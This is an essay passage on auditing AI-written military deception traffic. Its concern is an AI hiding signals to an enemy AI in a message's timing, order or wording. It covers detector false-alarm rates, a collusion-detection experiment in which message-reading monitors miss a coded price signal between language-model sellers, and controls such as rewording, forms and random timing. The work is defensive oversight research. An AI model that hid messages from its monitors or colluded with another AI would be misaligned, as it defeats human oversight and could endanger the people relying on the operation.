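The US Army requires new approval for anything more than a minor change to a deception, but planners may alter the timing or order of individual events if the deception as a whole stays much the same. This makes sense in a war, when a bridge may fall or a storm may ground aircraft. But an AI doing the planners' job could hide a signal in the timing or order of events without asking anyone to approve the changes.

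Few people see enough of a deception plan to notice anything wrong with its messages. The Army manual limits access to the full plan to a few people. NATO wants each unit to know just enough to play its part, and tells planners to give the deception an operation name and never call it a deception plan. These precautions protect the operation from spies and careless talk, but they also mean that an auditor could read a file of false messages without learning that they were false or why they were sent.

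The approval rules may also become hard to follow. The article in Small Wars Journal argues that armies should use deception down to the squad level, because a drone or a radio detector can now find even a small group of soldiers. Its examples are false observation posts, decoy obstacles and empty tents that give off heat. If squads did the same with radio messages, a commander two levels up could hardly approve each one.

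### Why an odd message may be innocent

To an auditor, a careless disclosure in ordinary traffic is a warning sign, but a deception plan may call for one. NATO's deception techniques include "the mistake", which makes the enemy think it has learned something valuable through negligence or a breach of security, and "the piece of bad luck", which makes the enemy think it has learned it through an accident that nobody could have prevented. The US Army also recommends releasing the parts of a story by several means and at varied times so that a systematic plan looks random, so an indiscreet message sent at a strange hour may be part of the plan.

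Checking whether the messages are true is not enough, because most of what the enemy sees in a good deception is true. *JP 3-13.4*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for all the American services, recommends a very high ratio of truthful to deceptive indicators. A hidden signal could also be true even when the message carrying it is false, for example if a sending AI told the enemy that the threat in the message was empty.

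An auditor of a press release can ask a few typical readers how they understood it. The auditor can't question the enemy's AI, and its owners would be unlikely to report what it found. The auditor therefore has to wait for the enemy to act, but a deception often aims to keep the enemy from acting. Before the 1991 offensive to liberate Kuwait, the American-led coalition wanted the Iraqi forces to stay where they were, expecting an attack from the east, while its main army moved west. About 20,000 troops kept up the pretence opposite some 80,000 Iraqis. The Iraqis stayed, but they might also have stayed if they had missed some of the deceptive messages or been too slow to move.

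### Two signals in 10,000 messages

Suppose a government sends 10,000 messages and two of them carry hidden signals. It has a detector that catches 90 percent of such signals, so on average it will flag 1.8 of the two. In ordinary traffic, the detector also flags 1 percent of innocent messages. In deception traffic it flags 10 percent, because authorised deception looks odd. All these figures are invented, but they show how much the false alarms matter:

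| | 1% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged that carry a signal | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Innocent messages flagged | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flagged messages that carry a signal | about 1.8% | about 0.18% |

About 98 of every 100 alarms are false even with the better detector. With the worse one, reviewers would have to read more than 500 flagged messages to find one real case. If each message took half an hour, the full review would take about 500 hours, compared with 50 for the ordinary traffic. One American battalion sent 230 false messages a day in 1944, and at that rate it would take about six weeks to send 10,000. The reviewers might also fail to recognise a hidden signal when they read it, as Lauwers's captors did.

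Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, using a scenario in which AI searches for military targets. People can analyse only a small part of the incoming intelligence, so the AI searches it and they confirm what it finds. An enemy could use decoys to swamp them with false detections until they had to ignore the AI. In deception traffic, the government's own planners would be writing the decoys.

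A second detector would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If each detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent messages, only about one innocent message in the 10,000 would be flagged by both, and about 62 percent of the messages that both flagged would be real cases. If each wrongly flagged 10 percent, only 1.6 percent of the messages that both flagged would be real cases. These estimates are probably too hopeful for deception traffic, since a deliberate mistake would look suspicious to both detectors.

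Using reviewers who know the plan would help more. They could see that a strange message was event 214 on the schedule and set it aside. If this brought false alarms back down from 10 percent to 1 percent, the other reviewers would have about 900 fewer messages to read. But the government would have to tell more people its secret, so commanders prefer not to do it.

### Testing the listener instead of the message

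A message can look innocent to everyone except a partner who knows the code. *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) therefore tests how the partner reacts. The experiment used simulated markets, each with three sellers and three buyers, all played by the Chinese language model DeepSeek v4-flash. Each market lasted ten hours, and every hour each seller could post a remark for the other sellers to read.

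In some markets, one seller had private instructions to hold its price when another seller's remark began with S and to lower it when the remark began with L. A script supplied the remarks, with an S version and an L version of each that meant the same thing.

Denamganaï then replayed the partner's recorded prompts with the latest remark reworded, and measured how much the partner's pricing changed. An outsider, a fresh copy of the same model, received the same prompts without the partner's private instructions and notes. If the partner lowers its price in nine of ten replays after the original remark but in only three of ten after the reworded one, and otherwise holds it, the change is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The final score is the partner's change minus the outsider's, after a correction for random variation in each model's answers.

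With the code alone, the score was 0.59. It was still about 0.5 when the first seller also stated an intention openly, whether it agreed with the letter or contradicted it. In the three kinds of market without a code, the score was between −0.10 and −0.01. In one of these, a seller announced its intentions openly and the outsider reacted to the announcements, but rewording them kept their meaning, so it produced no gap between partner and outsider.

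Two monitors that only read the messages did badly. A language model that read just the scripted seller's remarks found no collusion in any of 50 markets. Given everyone's remarks, it flagged nine of the ten markets where nobody had been told to collude, but only six of the ten with the code alone. The other sellers had been talking openly about minimum prices, which a sensible monitor might well find suspicious. The code was harder to notice than this ordinary talk, and a hidden signal might likewise be harder to notice than the authorised oddities around it.

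The result is clear, but it comes from one game and one model, with ten markets of each kind. The experimenter supplied the code and the remarks, so the result does not show that an AI would invent such a code. The two sellers also did not know about the test. The method can't detect a code that depends on a message's meaning rather than its wording. It also gave a score near zero when two sellers shared a bonus and had no code, because they could collude without a private message.

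A government could not run this test on its enemy's AI, because it would need the AI's recorded prompts, a way to replay them and a record of what the AI did in response. It could build a stand-in, but a stand-in without the private code would be another outsider, and comparing two outsiders would reveal nothing about the partner. There might be no private code if the signal relied on a convention that both AIs would arrive at independently. Denamganaï warns that an outsider built from the same model could share such a convention, which would shrink the gap between the partner and the outsider.

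Testing messages on a stand-in for the enemy's AI has some value. Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier to be 73 percent accurate and then altered pictures to fool it. With full knowledge of the classifier, they cut its accuracy to 8 percent. Without its training data or design, they developed the alterations on a model of their own and still cut its accuracy to 18 percent. An outsider can therefore learn a good deal about one model's weaknesses by studying another. But a picture that fools two classifiers is different from a sentence that two AIs both interpret as a message, and a stand-in could easily miss a signal that only the enemy's AI would recognise.

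The test would be more useful to the government whose AI reads the messages. Because it owns the AI, it could reword an intercepted cable and see whether the AI's report changed. A large change would suggest that the AI was relying on something in the wording that the government's analysts should examine.

### Leaving the AI less to decide

Most of the practical checks limit what the sending AI can choose, so they work even if nobody recognises a signal. The most important is to have people set the aim and write the story. Reviewers can then ask which event a message belongs to and what the enemy should conclude from it, so a message that pointed to the wrong coast would stand out. The commanders of 1969 could not do this because nobody had told them the purpose of their alert. This check takes up experienced planners' time, and it lets more people know the story, any of whom might reveal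 it.

Even when the story is controlled, the small details still have to be chosen. The US Army says that planners may need "supporting observables", the ordinary activities that make the important events believable. These might include messages about pay, spare parts and leave, any of which would work about equally well. People could take such messages from recordings of real units, as the British did with exercises in 1944, and choose among them at random, so that an AI would have nothing to decide. Somebody would have to check the old messages for real secrets and outdated names, and the enemy might recognise them if a unit repeated them too often.

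Simmons's remedy was to remove the sender's free choices, and fixed formats and small vocabularies apply it to words. Consider a form on which a unit reports its fuel, ammunition, vehicles and troops, each at one of four levels. There are 256 ways to complete it (4 × 4 × 4 × 4), so an AI that could pick the levels freely would have eight bits for a hidden signal. That is much less than the 37 or so in a short cable, but still enough for a simple message. A form is therefore a good check only if people also decide what goes into it, because the AI has no choice left once human planners fix all four levels.

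Forms have few drawbacks where real units use them anyway. The drawbacks grow if a government puts everything on forms, because the US Army requires a deception to match what the enemy knows of the force's habits. Listeners used to hearing about rum and paternity suits would notice if an army sent only numbers. Forms would restrict diplomats more than soldiers, since diplomats often need sentences that aren't on any list of approved phrases.

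In independent rewording, a person or a separate AI rewrites every message before it goes out, whether or not anyone suspects it. Unlike a detector, this raises no false alarms. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt in which rewording limited the hidden content to about three bits per kilobyte of text. A 300-word cable is a little under two kilobytes, so about five bits would survive at that rate. The figure applies to the codes that Roger and Greenblatt built, and other codes may survive rewording better or worse. Rewording also doesn't remove signals that depend on which facts the message contains.

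Rewording may also change a message's meaning. In the later markets of Denamganaï's experiment, a small language model reworded 160 remarks, and an automatic judge rated nine as changed in meaning. At that rate, a unit sending 230 messages a day would send about 13 with a changed meaning. A better model would presumably make fewer errors, but even one error could matter in a warning to a nuclear power. In deception traffic, the rewriter might also correct a mistake the planners had made on purpose. To prevent this, somebody would have to mark the words that must stay, and would need to know part of the plan to do so. Rewording therefore suits routine military chatter better than a carefully negotiated diplomatic text.

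Timing and routing are easier to take away from the AI. Human planners could approve a channel and a period of, say, two hours, and a simple random device could pick the minute. The AI could then not signal by sending an alert on an open circuit, as General Power did in 1962, or by delaying a message by ten minutes. The device should follow the habits of real units, which send more messages at some hours than at others.

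This check has limits because the deception often depends on timing. Planners may want a message to go out while a certain enemy satellite is overhead, or early enough for the enemy's analysts to report it before a decision. NATO warns that departing from the planned times could make the enemy misread the signs or expose the operation. In such cases a person should choose the time. For all other messages, choosing a random time within an approved period takes little effort, and probably brings more benefit for that effort than any of the other measures.

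### Checking after the message has gone

A complete archive would let later reviewers look for patterns that no single message could show. It should hold the AI's instructions, its discarded drafts and the finished text, along with each event's number and the name of whoever approved it. The US Army already asks for a report after a deception ends, comparing what the planners intended with what happened. The water message from Midway shows what can go wrong without such records. A historian searched the files and found no order for it.

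If reviewers had many messages, they could check whether the AI made different choices when it knew that the enemy was listening. They could also re-examine old messages with better tools or new evidence about what the enemy had understood. These reviews could not undo a signal that had already arrived, but they might stop later ones, and an AI that expected a thorough review might be less willing to try sending one.

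Losing an archive of this kind would be very dangerous, because it would contain both the true plan and the lies. The archive could also mislead the government that kept it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to identify and isolate the false information a deception produces, so that their own staffs don't mistake it for fact. An AI trained on unlabelled archives could make the same mistake. But labels make the archive more valuable to a spy, so a government would have to store it separately and let only a small team read it.

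Comparing the enemy's reactions with the plan is the only check for a signal's effect. Under the NATO doctrine, planners should write down the reaction they want to each main group of events, and record how the enemy normally behaves before the deception starts. Analysts can then watch for reactions that the deception story does not explain. In 1944 the Allies also learned from decrypts what the enemy believed.

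Without such decrypts, a government can learn very little about a single message from the enemy's reaction. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the enemy does something unexpected after 20 percent of innocent messages and after 30 percent of those with a hidden signal. An unexpected reaction would raise the chance that a message carried a signal from two in 10,000 to about three in 10,000. The enemy may also believe a message but be unable to act on it, as NATO points out, or may be responding to something else.

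A government would learn more by comparing many messages. It could have people write a randomly chosen half of its deception traffic and the AI write the rest, then see whether the enemy reacted differently to the two halves. This would take a long time and a great deal of intelligence work, which would otherwise go to learning the enemy's plans. NATO adds that paying too much attention to one part of an operation can give the deception away.

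*Why the Army Needs Deception Groups*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, proposes a standing unit under a colonel to do much of this work. It would run false radio networks, keep a library of what real units sound like and collect evidence of the enemy's reactions. The unit would have the plan, the messages and the results in one place, where an auditor could compare them. But it would also have an interest in reporting success, so the auditor should report to someone outside the unit.

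### Keeping AI out

The surest check is to use no AI in deception traffic. An AI then could not add anything unauthorised, though a human signaller still could. The government would also not have to show an AI its files on how the enemy reads intercepts.

Armies are moving in the other direction. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) described a Californian desert trial of TrapRadio, an Australian-designed system that uses AI to imitate valuable targets and confuse enemy operators. According to Ebbutt, in *PentenAmio reveals TrapRadio electronic deception system*, the user chooses the number and size of the imaginary units, their types of radio and how busy they should seem, and the AI creates the radio signatures and network behaviour that such units would typically have. At an arms fair in September 2025, one transmitter imitated three radio networks on different frequencies.

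TrapRadio's ten-watt transmitter could not have replaced all the radio teams that imitated American divisions in 1944, but an army that refused such tools would need many more trained people to achieve the same effect. It would also adapt more slowly when the enemy changed how it listened. For a small army facing drones and radio detectors, this could lead to deaths, whereas the hidden signal is a danger nobody has yet observed.

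As a compromise, AI could imitate radio signatures while people or old recordings supplied the words. The AI would still make choices about the pattern of transmissions, so a random device should make as many of those choices as possible. The military's need-to-know rule makes the auditor's job harder, but it would be useful if the government applied it to the AI. To imitate a supply unit, an AI needs information about how supply units sound, but not about which enemy AI is listening or which false message that AI accepted last week. Withholding this information would make the deception less closely fitted to its audience, which is acceptable for most traffic but might not be for a deception on which an invasion depended.

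A ban limited to deception traffic would not cover an embassy's ordinary cables. If an AI drafted those cables and a rival read them, the AI could still hide a signal in them, though inspectors would have no authorised lies to sort through.
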